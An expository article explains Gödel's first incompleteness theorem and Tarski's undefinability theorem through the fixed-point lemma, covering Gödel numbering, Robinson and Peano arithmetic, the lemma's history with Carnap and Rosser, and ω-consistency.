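# Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem and Tarski's Undefinability Theorem, Compared Through the Fixed-Point Lemma

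## What the two theorems say

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and Tarski's undefinability theorem are results in mathematical logic about the arithmetic of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Kurt Gödel published the first in 1931, showing that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could recognize can prove or disprove every sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in 1933, is that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of that language. Textbooks tend to prove the two theorems within a few pages of each other because both follow from one short lemma.

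Gödel's result addressed a goal that David Hilbert and his students pursued in the 1920s. They wanted to put all of mathematics into symbolic axioms, as Giuseppe Peano had done for the natural numbers in 1889. According to *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2019), Hilbert wanted a proof, by safe and finite means, that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. He also expected the axioms to settle every mathematical question, so that for any sentence, one could prove either it or its negation.

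### The language of arithmetic and its standard model

The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "successor" (the next number), the signs +, × and =, and variables x, y, z. It also has the logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). Its names for numbers, such as SS0 for two and SSSSS0 for five, are called numerals. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) adds the sign <, but one can also treat x < y as short for ∃z(y = Sz + x).

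These symbols get their meaning from an interpretation. The intended one is the standard model, N, in which the variables range over the natural numbers, 0 stands for zero, S for adding one, and + and × for addition and multiplication. From here on, "true" means true in N, and N ⊨ φ means that φ is true in N.

The formula ∀x∃y(x = y + y) means that every number is even, which is false. Without the ∀x, it becomes ∃y(x = y + y), which is neither true nor false because the variable x is now free and can stand for any number. This formula is true of the even numbers and no others, so it defines the set of even numbers. In general, a set of numbers is definable if some formula is true in N of exactly its members. A formula with no free variables, such as ∀x∃y(x = y + y), is called a sentence.

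The primes are definable too, by x ≠ S0 ∧ ∀y∀z(x = y × z → (y = S0 ∨ z = S0)). Some sets of numbers have no defining formula, because one can put all the formulas into a single infinite list, and Georg Cantor showed that one cannot do this with all the sets of numbers. Tarski's theorem goes further than this argument by identifying a particular set of interest that has no defining formula.

### Theories and proofs

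Nothing so far has involved axioms, because a sentence is true or false in N whether or not anyone can prove it. Proving a sentence requires a theory, which is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by logic.

The standard example of a weak theory is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, after Raphael Robinson. It has seven axioms (Heck lists eight, the last of which governs <), and each holds for all x and y:

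1. Sx ≠ 0
2. Sx = Sy → x = y
3. x + 0 = x
4. x + Sy = S(x + y)
5. x × 0 = 0
6. x × Sy = (x × y) + x
7. x ≠ 0 → ∃y(x = Sy)

A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom (of the theory or of logic) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One such rule, modus ponens, lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, we start from SS0 + SS0. Axiom 4 turns this into S(SS0 + S0), applying axiom 4 again gives SS(SS0 + 0), and axiom 3 turns that into SSSS0. A program can check the steps by comparing strings of symbols with the axioms and rules, without any insight into numbers. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T has a proof of φ, and T ⊬ φ means that it has none.

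Q can prove the correct values of particular sums and products, but it often cannot prove generalizations about numbers. For example, it proves every particular instance of the commutativity of addition, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but not ∀x∀y(x + y = y + x). It does not even prove that no number is its own successor, ∀x(x ≠ Sx). Heck shows this with a structure that contains the natural numbers and one additional object, Augustus Caesar, who is his own successor. With suitable sums and products for Caesar, all the axioms of Q are true in this structure, but ∀x(x ≠ Sx) is false. Anything provable from a set of axioms is true in every structure where those axioms are true, so Q does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx).

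Peano arithmetic, or PA, repairs such gaps by adding induction to Q:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀xφ(x)

Every formula φ(x) of the language yields an axiom of this form, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence has this form is routine. PA does prove that addition is commutative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats PA as the standard system of arithmetic of this kind.

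Gödel's theorem needs names for four properties that a theory can have.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding 0 = S0 to Q makes it inconsistent, because axiom 1 implies 0 ≠ S0. The resulting theory proves every sentence, since in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

A theory is sound if it proves only sentences that are true in N. Q is sound, since its axioms are true in N and logic preserves truth. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. One example is Q with the added axiom ∃x(x = Sx), "some number is its own successor". All eight axioms are true in the Caesar structure, so no contradiction follows from them. The theory is therefore consistent, but it is unsound because the new axiom is false in N.

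A theory is complete if, for every sentence φ of its language, it proves φ or it proves ¬φ. Q is incomplete because it proves neither ∀x(x ≠ Sx) nor its negation. Heck's smallest example of a complete theory has the single axiom ∀x∀y(x = y), "there is only one thing", in a language with no arithmetical symbols. Gödel's *completeness* theorem, proved in 1929, uses the word in a different sense. It establishes that the rules of logic suffice to derive whatever follows from given axioms, not that those axioms decide every sentence.

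A theory is effectively axiomatized if a program can check whether any given formula is an axiom. Q and PA are both effectively axiomatized. A program can also list the theorems of any such theory by going through all finite lists of formulas and printing the last formula of each list that is a proof.

### Turning formulas into numbers

Both theorems concern formulas about formulas, but the language of arithmetic has terms only for numbers. Gödel solved this problem by assigning every expression a code number.

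First give each symbol a number of its own, say 1 for 0, 2 for S, 3 for +, 4 for × and 5 for =, and so on through the rest. The choice is arbitrary as long as one sticks to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* then works through the formula 0 = 0. Its symbols have the numbers 1, 5, 1. Take the first three primes, raise them to these powers and multiply:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430

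So 2430 is the Gödel number of 0 = 0. The false sentence 0 = S0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 2, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² × 7¹ = 85,050. Because a number breaks down into primes in only one way, we can also recover the symbols from a code. For example, 12 is 2² × 3¹, which gives the symbol numbers 2, 1 and therefore S0. Many numbers don't code anything. For example, 10 is 2 × 5, which skips the prime 3.

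A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded the same way, with the codes of its formulas as the exponents. Even a one-line proof consisting of 0 = 0 gets the code 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. Nobody computes with such numbers, and the argument needs only that they exist.

The gain is that facts about expressions become facts about their codes. An expression begins with the symbol 0 exactly when the exponent of 2 in its code is 1, and that is to say when the code is even but not a multiple of 4. The language of arithmetic can put this directly:

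∃y(x = SS0 × y) ∧ ¬∃y(x = SSSS0 × y)

This formula is about divisibility, but when x is the code of an expression, it also tells us whether that expression begins with 0. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a similar example in which the variables are coded as 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "x is a variable" becomes "x = 2¹²⁺²ʸ for some y".

The same method works beyond these easy examples. If a program can check some property of expressions, then a program can check the matching property of numbers, and every property of numbers that a program can check is defined by a formula in the language of arithmetic. (That last step is a theorem, and not an obvious one, since the language has only addition and multiplication to work with.) A program can check proofs in PA, so there is a formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof in PA of the sentence that the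 second codes. The provability predicate, Prov(x), is the formula "there is a number y such that y codes a proof in PA of the sentence coded by x". It is true of exactly the codes of PA's theorems. Any other effectively axiomatized theory has a provability predicate too.

Corner quotes around an expression denote its code. For example, ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the number 2430. Inside a formula, ⌜0 = 0⌝ means the numeral for 2430, which is 2430 copies of S followed by a 0.

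### The two statements

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, runs as follows. Let T be a consistent, effectively axiomatized theory that proves at least what Q proves. Then T is incomplete: there is a sentence G in its language such that

T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G.

This is the syntactic version, so called because it mentions only what T proves. (Gödel himself assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) The semantic version brings in truth. If T is a sound and effectively axiomatized theory in the language of arithmetic, then there is a sentence G such that

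N ⊨ G and T ⊬ G.

The theorem rules out a complete theory only under certain conditions, and all of them matter. If the axioms are all the sentences true in N, the resulting theory, often called true arithmetic, is sound and complete by construction, but Gödel's theorem implies that it has no set of axioms that a program can recognize. If every sentence is an axiom, a program can easily recognize the axioms and the theory is complete, but it is inconsistent. Multiplication matters too, since Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone is complete. More surprisingly, Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the *real* numbers with both addition and multiplication is also complete. No formula in its language defines the whole numbers among the reals, so Gödel's coding cannot be carried out in it.

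As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, provability here always means provability in some particular theory, so it is a mistake to conclude, as people often do, that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can add G to T as an axiom, and the enlarged theory proves G in one line. But if the enlarged theory is consistent, it still meets the conditions of the theorem, so it leaves some other sentence undecided. A better choice of axioms can settle ∀x(x ≠ Sx), which Q leaves undecided, but no choice that meets the theorem's conditions can remove the incompleteness Gödel found.

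Tarski's theorem starts from the set of codes of true sentences. This is a perfectly definite set of numbers: 2430 belongs to it and 85,050 does not. The theorem is that the set is not definable. There is no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic such that, for every sentence φ of that language,

N ⊨ True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

The T-schema consists of the equivalences True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Tarski held that any adequate definition of truth must yield all of them, just as anyone who understands the English word "true" accepts that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In the syntactic version of his theorem, if a consistent theory T proves everything Q proves, then there is no formula True(x) for which T proves every instance of the schema.

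Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that satisfies the schema for every sentence of arithmetic, though it is easy to find one that does so for any finite set of sentences. The formula "x = 2430" satisfies the schema for 0 = 0 and for 0 = S0, because it holds of the first sentence's code and not of the second's. It fails for S0 = S0, which is also true but has a different code. The formula can be extended to include that code, and then others, but no single formula works for the whole language. Arithmetical truth is still well defined, since the set of true arithmetical sentences can be defined in the richer language of set theory, though not in the language of arithmetic itself.

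Unlike Tarski's theorem, Gödel's requires the theory to be effectively axiomatized, meaning that a program can recognize its axioms. True arithmetic has no such axiomatization, so only Tarski's theorem applies to it.

An arithmetical formula defines the set of sentences provable in PA, but no such formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. Both theorems follow from the fixed-point lemma, which supplies, for any formula ψ(x), a sentence θ equivalent to ψ(⌜θ⌝). Gödel's proof uses the lemma to construct a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute, and Tarski's uses it to show that no formula defining truth exists.

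## The fixed-point lemma, 1931 to 1934

The fixed-point lemma is also called the diagonal lemma. For example, if ψ(x) means "x is even", the lemma gives a sentence θ that is true exactly when its own Gödel number is even. Gödel constructed one sentence of this kind in 1931. In 1934 Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, noticed that the same construction works for any formula.

Such a sentence has to pick out its own code indirectly, by describing a calculation that ends in that number. Arithmetic has no word like "this", and the x in ψ(x) cannot be replaced with the numeral for the code of the resulting sentence. The numeral for n has n + 1 symbols, and under the prime coding the code of an expression is always larger than the number of symbols in it, so a sentence containing the numeral for its own code would have to be longer than itself.

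### Self-reference in English

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an English sentence that works in this way:

"Yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation.

The part in quotation marks is a phrase without a subject. Appending a phrase to its own quotation means writing it once inside quotation marks and then again without them. Doing this to "is short" gives the sentence "Is short" is short. Doing it to Quine's phrase gives Quine's sentence, which means that the result of doing so is false. The sentence is therefore equivalent to the claim that it is false, without containing the words "this sentence".

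It sounds paradoxical only because Quine chose the property of being false. Other properties work just as well:

"Has eighteen words when appended to its own quotation" has eighteen words when appended to its own quotation.

The phrase has nine words, so two copies have eighteen, and the sentence is true. If we change "eighteen" to "nineteen", it is false. Both sentences are about themselves, and neither is paradoxical. Each quotes only half of itself and describes an operation that turns that half into the whole.

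### Gödel's sentence of 1931

Gödel's paper, *Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia Mathematica* (1931), concerns the system of logic that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out in *Principia Mathematica*. The paper's opening section sketches the construction, which Smith restates in modern notation in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*.

List all the formulas of the system that have one free variable for numbers: φ₀(x), φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. Into each formula, substitute its own position in the list, which gives the sentences φ₀(0), φ₁(1), φ₂(2) and so on. The system proves some of these sentences and not others. Now suppose that some formula of the system defines the set of numbers n for which φₙ(n) is not provable. The list contains every formula with one free variable, so it contains this one, say as φ_q. Then for every n,

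φ_q(n) is true if and only if φₙ(n) is not provable.

This holds for every number, so it holds for q:

φ_q(q) is true if and only if φ_q(q) is not provable.

The word "diagonal" comes from picturing a table with a row for each formula and a column for each number, so that φ₀(0), φ₁(1), φ₂(2) lie along its diagonal. Cantor used a similar table to prove that no list contains all the sets of numbers. Given any list of sets, he formed the set of numbers n that are not in the n-th set, which differs from every set on the list. Gödel's formula φ_q also comes from the diagonal, but it is on the list of formulas, so its row crosses the diagonal at the sentence φ_q(q). According to *More on the Diagonal* (2013), Carnap, not Gödel, drew the strong connection between Cantor's argument and the incompleteness theorems.

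The whole sketch assumes that a formula of the system can define "φₙ(n) is not provable", and Gödel devoted most of the paper to justifying this assumption. He replaced positions in a list with code numbers and built the relation "m codes a proof of the formula with code n" from simple functions on numbers in 45 steps.

In the official version, let sub(m, n) be the code of the result of putting the numeral for n in place of the variable y in the formula with code m, and let Prf(x, z) mean that x codes a proof of the formula with code z. Gödel's construction then starts from the formula

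∀x¬Prf(x, sub(y, y)).

This formula has some code p. Putting the numeral for p in place of y gives the sentence

∀x¬Prf(x, sub(p, p)).

By definition, sub(p, p) is the code of the sentence we get by putting p's numeral into the formula with code p. That is the sentence we have just written down, so it is true if and only if no number codes a proof of it. Gödel's own text is harder to follow because he wrote about the code numbers instead of the formulas. The sentence appears there as "17 Gen r".

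### Carnap's generalization

Gödel did not state a general lemma in 1931. Carnap came close to one in his 1934 book *Logische Syntax der Sprache* (*The Logical Syntax of Language*), and Smith explains how little Carnap had to add. If we abbreviate ∀x¬Prf(x, y) as φ(y), Gödel's sentence is φ(sub(p, p)), where p is the code of φ(sub(y, y)). To check that sub(p, p) is the code of the whole sentence, we need only the definition of sub, not the meaning of φ. We can therefore replace φ with any other formula, and the resulting sentence is true if and only if that formula is true of the sentence's code. Carnap gives this argument in §35. In §36 he applies it to "not provable" to show that one of his own formal systems, Language II, is incomplete.

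Gödel credited Carnap almost at once. In 1934 he lectured on his results at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser took notes that Gödel corrected. The lectures briefly mention the general construction, and Smith (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, says Gödel attributes it to Carnap in footnote 23. Later authors have mostly followed Gödel. Gaifman (2004), in *Logic and Computation Seminar*, describes the fixed-point theorem as "first stated by Carnap in 1934", while Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, names it after both Gödel and Carnap.

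### The proof

Let T be a theory that proves everything Q proves, and let ψ(x) be a formula whose only free variable is x. The aim is to find a sentence θ such that T ⊢ θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝).

The diagonal function, d, is the arithmetic counterpart of appending a phrase to its own quotation. If n is the code of a formula φ(x) with x as its only free variable, then d(n) is the code of the sentence φ(n), which we get by replacing x with the numeral for n. Otherwise, d(n) = 0.

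One example is the formula x = 0, which Lipton (2020) also uses in *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic*. If x has the symbol number 6, the formula's code is 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 77,760. To find d(77,760), we factor the number into primes, read off the formula x = 0, replace x with the numeral for 77,760, and encode the result. The new sentence is SS…S0 = 0, with 77,760 copies of S. It is false, and its code has more than 850,000 digits. Each step is mechanical, so a program can compute d for any input.

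The language of arithmetic has no symbol for d, so the proof needs a formula D(x, y) that means "d(x) = y". T must also be able to work with this formula. For every number n, T has to prove

∀y(D(n, y) ↔ y = d(n)),

where n and d(n) stand for numerals. When it does, D *represents* d in T. Every function that a program can compute has a formula that represents it in Q, and therefore in T. This is a substantial theorem in its own right.

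Part of the difficulty is getting T to prove that d(n) is the *only* value. Even if T proves R(n, m) when m is the right value and refutes it when m is any other number, a theory as weak as Q may still be unable to rule out that something other than a standard number, such as an object that is its own successor, also satisfies R(n, y). LibreTexts' *The Self Reference Lemma* solves this by adding a clause to R(x, y) which says that R(x, z) holds for no z smaller than y. Any nonstandard object comes after the right value and so fails the new clause.

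With D in hand, the rest is short.

1. Let β(x) be the formula ∃y(D(x, y) ∧ ψ(y)), where y is a variable that does not occur in ψ(x). It is true of a number n exactly when ψ is true of d(n).
2. Let b be the code of β(x).
3. Let θ be the sentence β(b), which is ∃y(D(b, y) ∧ ψ(y)).
4. Since b is the code of β(x), the definition of d makes d(b) the code of β(b). But β(b) is θ, so d(b) = ⌜θ⌝.
5. Since D represents d, T ⊢ ∀y(D(b, y) ↔ y = ⌜θ⌝).
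6. We can therefore replace D(b, y) in θ with y = ⌜θ⌝, which gives T ⊢ θ ↔ ∃y(y = ⌜θ⌝ ∧ ψ(y)).
7. To say that some number equal to ⌜θ⌝ satisfies ψ is just to say that ⌜θ⌝ satisfies ψ. So T ⊢ θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝).

This proves the lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* finishes its proof in the same way, but with a two-place substitution function like Gödel's sub instead of d.

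The ingredients match those of Quine's sentence:

| Quine's sentence | The proof |
|---|---|
| being a falsehood | ψ |
| appending a phrase to its own quotation | d |
| the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" | β(x) |
| the quotation of that phrase | the numeral for b |
| the whole sentence | θ |

### An example: "x is even"

Let ψ(x) be ∃z(x = z + z), which means that x is even. Then β(x) is

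∃y(D(x, y) ∧ ∃z(y = z + z)).

This formula is true of n when d(n) is even. It has a code b, and θ is

∃y(D(b, y) ∧ ∃z(y = z + z)).

By the lemma, θ is equivalent to the claim that ⌜θ⌝ is even. We can tell that θ is true without computing ⌜θ⌝, because the exponent of 2 in the prime factorization of any expression's code is at least 1, which makes the code even. T also proves θ. Q proves every correct sum of two particular numbers, so T proves that half of ⌜θ⌝ added to itself gives ⌜θ⌝. It follows in T that ⌜θ⌝ is even and, by the lemma, that θ holds.

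If ψ(x) is instead "x is *not* even", the construction gives a different sentence, equivalent to the claim that its own code is not even. Every code is even, so the sentence is false and T refutes it. A self-referring sentence of arithmetic can therefore be provable or refutable. Gödel's sentence is neither provable nor refutable because of the formula he used for ψ.

### True in N, or provable in T

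The proof above establishes the syntactic version of the lemma, in which T proves the equivalence. The semantic version is only that the equivalence is true in the standard model:

N ⊨ θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝).

The semantic version needs only a formula D(x, y) that defines the diagonal function d, meaning that D(n, m) is true in N exactly when d(n) = m. It does not involve axioms. The syntactic version needs T to represent d, so T must prove the right facts about D for each n. Smith describes this as the difference between what a language can express and what a theory can "capture".

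A formula can define d without representing it. Let D′(x, y) be

D(x, y) ∧ ∀z(z ≠ Sz).

The added clause is true in N, so D′ defines the same function as D. Running the construction with D′ and taking "x is even" for ψ gives a sentence θ′ for which θ′ ↔ ψ(⌜θ′⌝) is true in N. Q proves that ⌜θ′⌝ is even, but it can prove θ′ only if it can prove ∀z(z ≠ Sz), and Q cannot prove that no number is its own successor. Q therefore does not prove the equivalence.

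In the other direction, if we choose a formula D that represents d in Q, then Q proves θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝), and the equivalence is true in N because Q is sound. It is true even if we are working in a stronger theory that is unsound.

In reply to Smith's 2012 question on a mailing list, Harry Deutsch asked whether Gödel's completeness theorem might turn the semantic version of the lemma into the syntactic one. He withdrew the suggestion in a follow-up, *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)* (Deutsch, 2012). The completeness theorem guarantees a proof of a sentence only if the sentence is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and the semantic lemma concerns only N.

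This distinction complicates the credit Carnap usually gets. On Smith's reading, §35 contains only the semantic version, and Carnap's incompleteness argument in §36 relies on the soundness of Language II, so it doesn't require the system to prove the equivalence. Smith looked for the syntactic version later in the book and did not find it. He grants that the step from one to the other is very small, but Carnap did not take it. Gödel didn't take it in his 1934 lectures either, although he came within a line or two of G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) as a theorem of the system.

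Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, credits Rosser with making the provable version of the fixed-point lemma explicit in 1939. In 1962, Richard Montague published the most general form, in which the formulas may have further free variables. Smorynski complained in 1981 that many basic textbooks, including those by Kleene and Joseph Shoenfield, still left the lemma out.

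Both versions need a language in which substitution is definable, and Salehi (2022) shows how the lemma can fail without one. His language has addition, the sign < and a symbol for the operation that takes the code of a sentence to the code of its negation, but no multiplication. As Presburger's result on addition would suggest, a program can decide which sentences of this language are true. Salehi can therefore use a coding in which true sentences get even codes and all other expressions get odd ones. Under this coding, the formula "x is not even" has no fixed point. A sentence θ equivalent to "the code of θ is not even" would be true exactly when its code is odd, and therefore exactly when it is false. The language has a formula for "x is not even" but none for the diagonal function, so β(x) does not exist.

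### Equivalence and self-reference

The lemma does not fully justify the common and convenient description of θ as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property ψ.

θ contains the numeral for b, the code of β(x), rather than the numeral for its own code, which is much larger. Computing d(b) gives ⌜θ⌝. If the language had a function symbol for d, we could take θ to be ψ(d(b)), where the term d(b) names θ's code directly. The plain language of arithmetic has no such symbol, so θ picks out its code only by the description "the y such that D(b, y)".

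The sign ↔ means only that the two sides are both true or both false, or that a theory can prove this, not that they have the same subject matter. For example, the sentence 0 = 0 is also a fixed point for "x is even". Its code is 2430, and T proves both 0 = 0 and that 2430 is even, so T proves that the two are equivalent, even though 0 = 0 has nothing to do with its own code. Greg Johnson, a reader of Lipton's article, noticed the same thing about the formula x = 0. No expression has the code 0, so ⌜θ⌝ = 0 is false for every sentence θ, and any refutable sentence is a fixed point. The sentence β(b) has a better claim to be about itself because of the way we built it, but the lemma doesn't require a fixed point to be about itself.

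The lemma is not paradoxical either. Q proves every instance of it, and the axioms of Q are true in N, so the instances cannot contradict one another or any other truth. Quine's sentence is a paradox because English has the word "falsehood". Reproducing it in arithmetic would require a formula ψ(x) true of exactly the codes of false sentences. The lemma does not provide one, because it applies only to formulas that the language already has.

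### The complaint that the proof is opaque

No one disputes the proof, but many logicians dislike it. McGee (2002), in *Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem*, a handout for a logic course at MIT, tells students that he will write down a sentence and verify that it works, but that he cannot explain why he chose it. The lemma, he writes, "has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone." Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects similar remarks. Haim Gaifman wrote that the short proof "has the aura of a magician's trick", and Samuel Buss called it "rather tricky and difficult to conceptualize". Henryk Kotlarski found the lemma very intuitive in ordinary language and highly unintuitive in Peano arithmetic, and he wanted to prove Gödel's result without it. (Such proofs exist, and so do proofs that rely on weaker forms of the lemma.)

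These authors lack a reason to think of β(x) in the first place, and Lipton tries to recover one by working backwards. Suppose you remember only the statement of the lemma. You can't change ψ, but you can change what goes into it, so you try a formula β(x) of the form ψ(F(x)) for some function F not yet chosen. A sentence has no free variables, so you must replace x with a number, and the word "diagonal" suggests b, the code of β(x) itself. Then θ is ψ(F(b)). For this to be ψ(⌜θ⌝), F(b) has to be the code of β(b), which is the definition of the diagonal function d. This explains d well but doesn't really explain why one would put b into β, which Lipton concedes could be called the magic step.

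In *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, Serény starts from a puzzle that already contains that step. An adjective is heterological if it does not apply to itself. For example, "monosyllabic" is heterological because it has five syllables. If "heterological" is heterological, then it does not apply to itself, so it isn't heterological. If it isn't, then it does apply to itself, so it is. The sentence "'Heterological' is heterological" is therefore true if and only if it is false. Like Quine's sentence, it produces a paradox without using the word "this".

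Serény turns this sentence into the lemma by making a few changes. He replaces adjectives such as "long" with open sentences such as "x is long", which are the English counterpart of formulas with a free variable. Applying such an expression to itself now means putting its own name in place of x. He then writes out what "heterological" means and replaces "is false" with "has property p", where p can be anything. The result is an open sentence s(x), roughly:

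Putting the name of x in place of the variable in x gives a sentence with property p.

Putting the name of s into s gives a sentence that amounts to the claim that this very sentence has property p. In the formal version, Gödel numbers replace names, and the function d replaces the operation of putting an expression's name into that expression. The property p becomes ψ, s(x) becomes β(x), and the finished sentence becomes θ.

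This is a good answer to McGee. Someone who knew Grelling's paradox and tried to formalize it would arrive at β(x) one phrase at a time, without having to see seven or eight moves ahead, as McGee says Gödel did. Applying an expression to itself is still surprising, but it is the same surprise anyone feels on first meeting the word "heterological". Heck similarly reports in *The Diagonal Lemma* that students leave the arithmetical proof suspecting "dark magic", and makes the idea easier to see by presenting it in terms of expressions instead of numbers.

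Serény's translation does not make it easier to prove that arithmetic can represent d. An English speaker can easily put a name into a sentence, but in a theory that has only successor, addition and multiplication, the same step requires calculating with codes.

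## Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, 1931 to 1936: the lemma applied to provability

The first incompleteness theorem comes from applying the fixed-point lemma to the formula ¬Prov(x), "x is not provable". This gives a sentence G that is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G. If T is consistent, it cannot prove G. Gödel needed an assumption stronger than consistency to show that T cannot prove ¬G either. In 1936 Rosser replaced G with a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

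From here on, T is an effectively axiomatized theory in the language of arithmetic that proves everything Q proves.

### From checking proofs to Prov(x)

Given two numbers m and n, a program can work out whether m codes a proof in T of the sentence with code n:

1. Factor m into primes and read the exponents as a list of codes. If m skips a prime, or if some exponent does not code a formula, the answer is no.
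2. Check whether each formula on the list is an axiom, either of T or of logic.
3. If a formula is not an axiom, check whether it follows from earlier ones by a rule.
4. Check that the last exponent is n.

Step 3 is also arithmetic. A simple function takes the codes of φ and ψ to the code of φ → ψ. To check a use of modus ponens, the program searches the earlier exponents for p and q such that the function gives q when applied to p and the code of the current line. All the exponents are smaller than m, so the program has finitely many cases to try and always finishes.

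Every function that a program can compute has a formula that represents it in Q. If we apply this to the function whose value is 1 when the program answers yes and 0 when it answers no, we get a formula Prf(x, y) with two properties:

- If m codes a proof of the sentence with code n, then T ⊢ Prf(m, n).
- If m does not code such a proof, then T ⊢ ¬Prf(m, n).

The provability predicate adds one quantifier: Prov(x) is ∃yPrf(y, x).

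That quantifier ranges over all the natural numbers. A program can confirm that a sentence is a theorem by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the code of a proof, but if there is no proof, the search never ends.

T has a similar limitation. If 0 = 0 is an axiom of logic, then on its own it is a one-line proof with the code 2²⁴³⁰. So T ⊢ Prf(2²⁴³⁰, 2430), and therefore T ⊢ Prov(2430). The sentence 0 = S0 has the code 85,050, and if T is consistent, no number codes a proof of it. T then proves ¬Prf(0, 85050), ¬Prf(1, 85050) and so on for every number. But a proof in T can use only finitely many of these facts, and they do not add up to a proof of ∀y¬Prf(y, 85050), which covers all numbers at once. (If T is consistent and contains PA, it does not prove this sentence at all, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.)

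So T can always confirm that a theorem is provable, but it cannot always confirm that a sentence is unprovable. Gödel's proof uses the positive half of this:

If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝).

If T proves φ, then T also proves that φ is provable in T. The proof of φ has some code m, and T proves Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝). By logic, T then proves that some number codes a proof of φ.

### The Gödel sentence

Applying the fixed-point lemma to ¬Prov(x) gives a sentence G such that

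T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

In full, G is ∃y(D(b, y) ∧ ¬Prov(y)), where D represents the diagonal function and b is the code of ∃y(D(x, y) ∧ ¬Prov(y)). A program could output G if given a program that recognizes T's axioms.

If T is sound, it proves neither G nor ¬G. Suppose T proves G. Then Prov(⌜G⌝) is true, so G is false, which contradicts the soundness of T. So T does not prove G. Then ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true, and so is G. Since ¬G is therefore false, T does not prove ¬G either.

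*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that Gödel's main result does not require soundness, because almost the same argument works using only facts about what T proves.

**If T is consistent, T does not prove G.** Suppose T ⊢ G. Whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, so T ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝). But T also proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so T ⊢ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). T therefore proves both a sentence and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

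**If T is ω-consistent, T does not prove ¬G.** Suppose T ⊢ ¬G. By the same equivalence, T ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝), which is to say

T ⊢ ∃yPrf(y, ⌜G⌝).

If T is consistent, it does not prove G as well, so no number codes a proof of G. T can verify this for each number separately:

T ⊢ ¬Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), T ⊢ ¬Prf(1, ⌜G⌝), T ⊢ ¬Prf(2, ⌜G⌝), …

So T proves that some number codes a proof of G, and it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code one. No contradiction follows, because deriving a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences about particular numbers, and ruling out finitely many numbers is compatible with some other number coding a proof. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* still calls this "almost as bad" as inconsistency.

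Gödel called this defect ω-inconsistency, where ω is the usual symbol for the sequence of natural numbers. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ(x), it proves ∃xφ(x) and also proves ¬φ(n) for every number n. Otherwise it is ω-consistent. A theory that proves ¬G is therefore either inconsistent or ω-inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is also ω-inconsistent, and thus any theory that proves ¬G is ω-inconsistent, which completes the proof.

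Every sound theory is ω-consistent. If ∃xφ(x) is true in N, then φ(n) is true for some number n, so a sound theory does not prove ¬φ(n). But some consistent theories are ω-inconsistent. Q with the added axiom ∃x(x = Sx) is consistent, as the Caesar structure showed, yet it proves 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and so on for every number.

As Zach (2005) describes it in *Kurt Gödel, Paper on the Incompleteness Theorems (1931)*, the published theorem covers any ω-consistent axiomatic theory that has an effective proof procedure and is strong enough. According to Braithwaite's introduction to an English translation (1962), Gödel announced the discovery to the Vienna Academy of Sciences in 1930. He also planned a second part of the paper but never published it.

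The argument uses ω-consistency only for the formula Prf(x, ⌜G⌝), and a program can check whether a given number satisfies that formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore assumes only 1-consistency, which is roughly ω-consistency restricted to formulas of this kind. A 1-consistent theory may prove false sentences, but it doesn't prove a false sentence of the form "some number has property P" if a program can check whether any given number has P.

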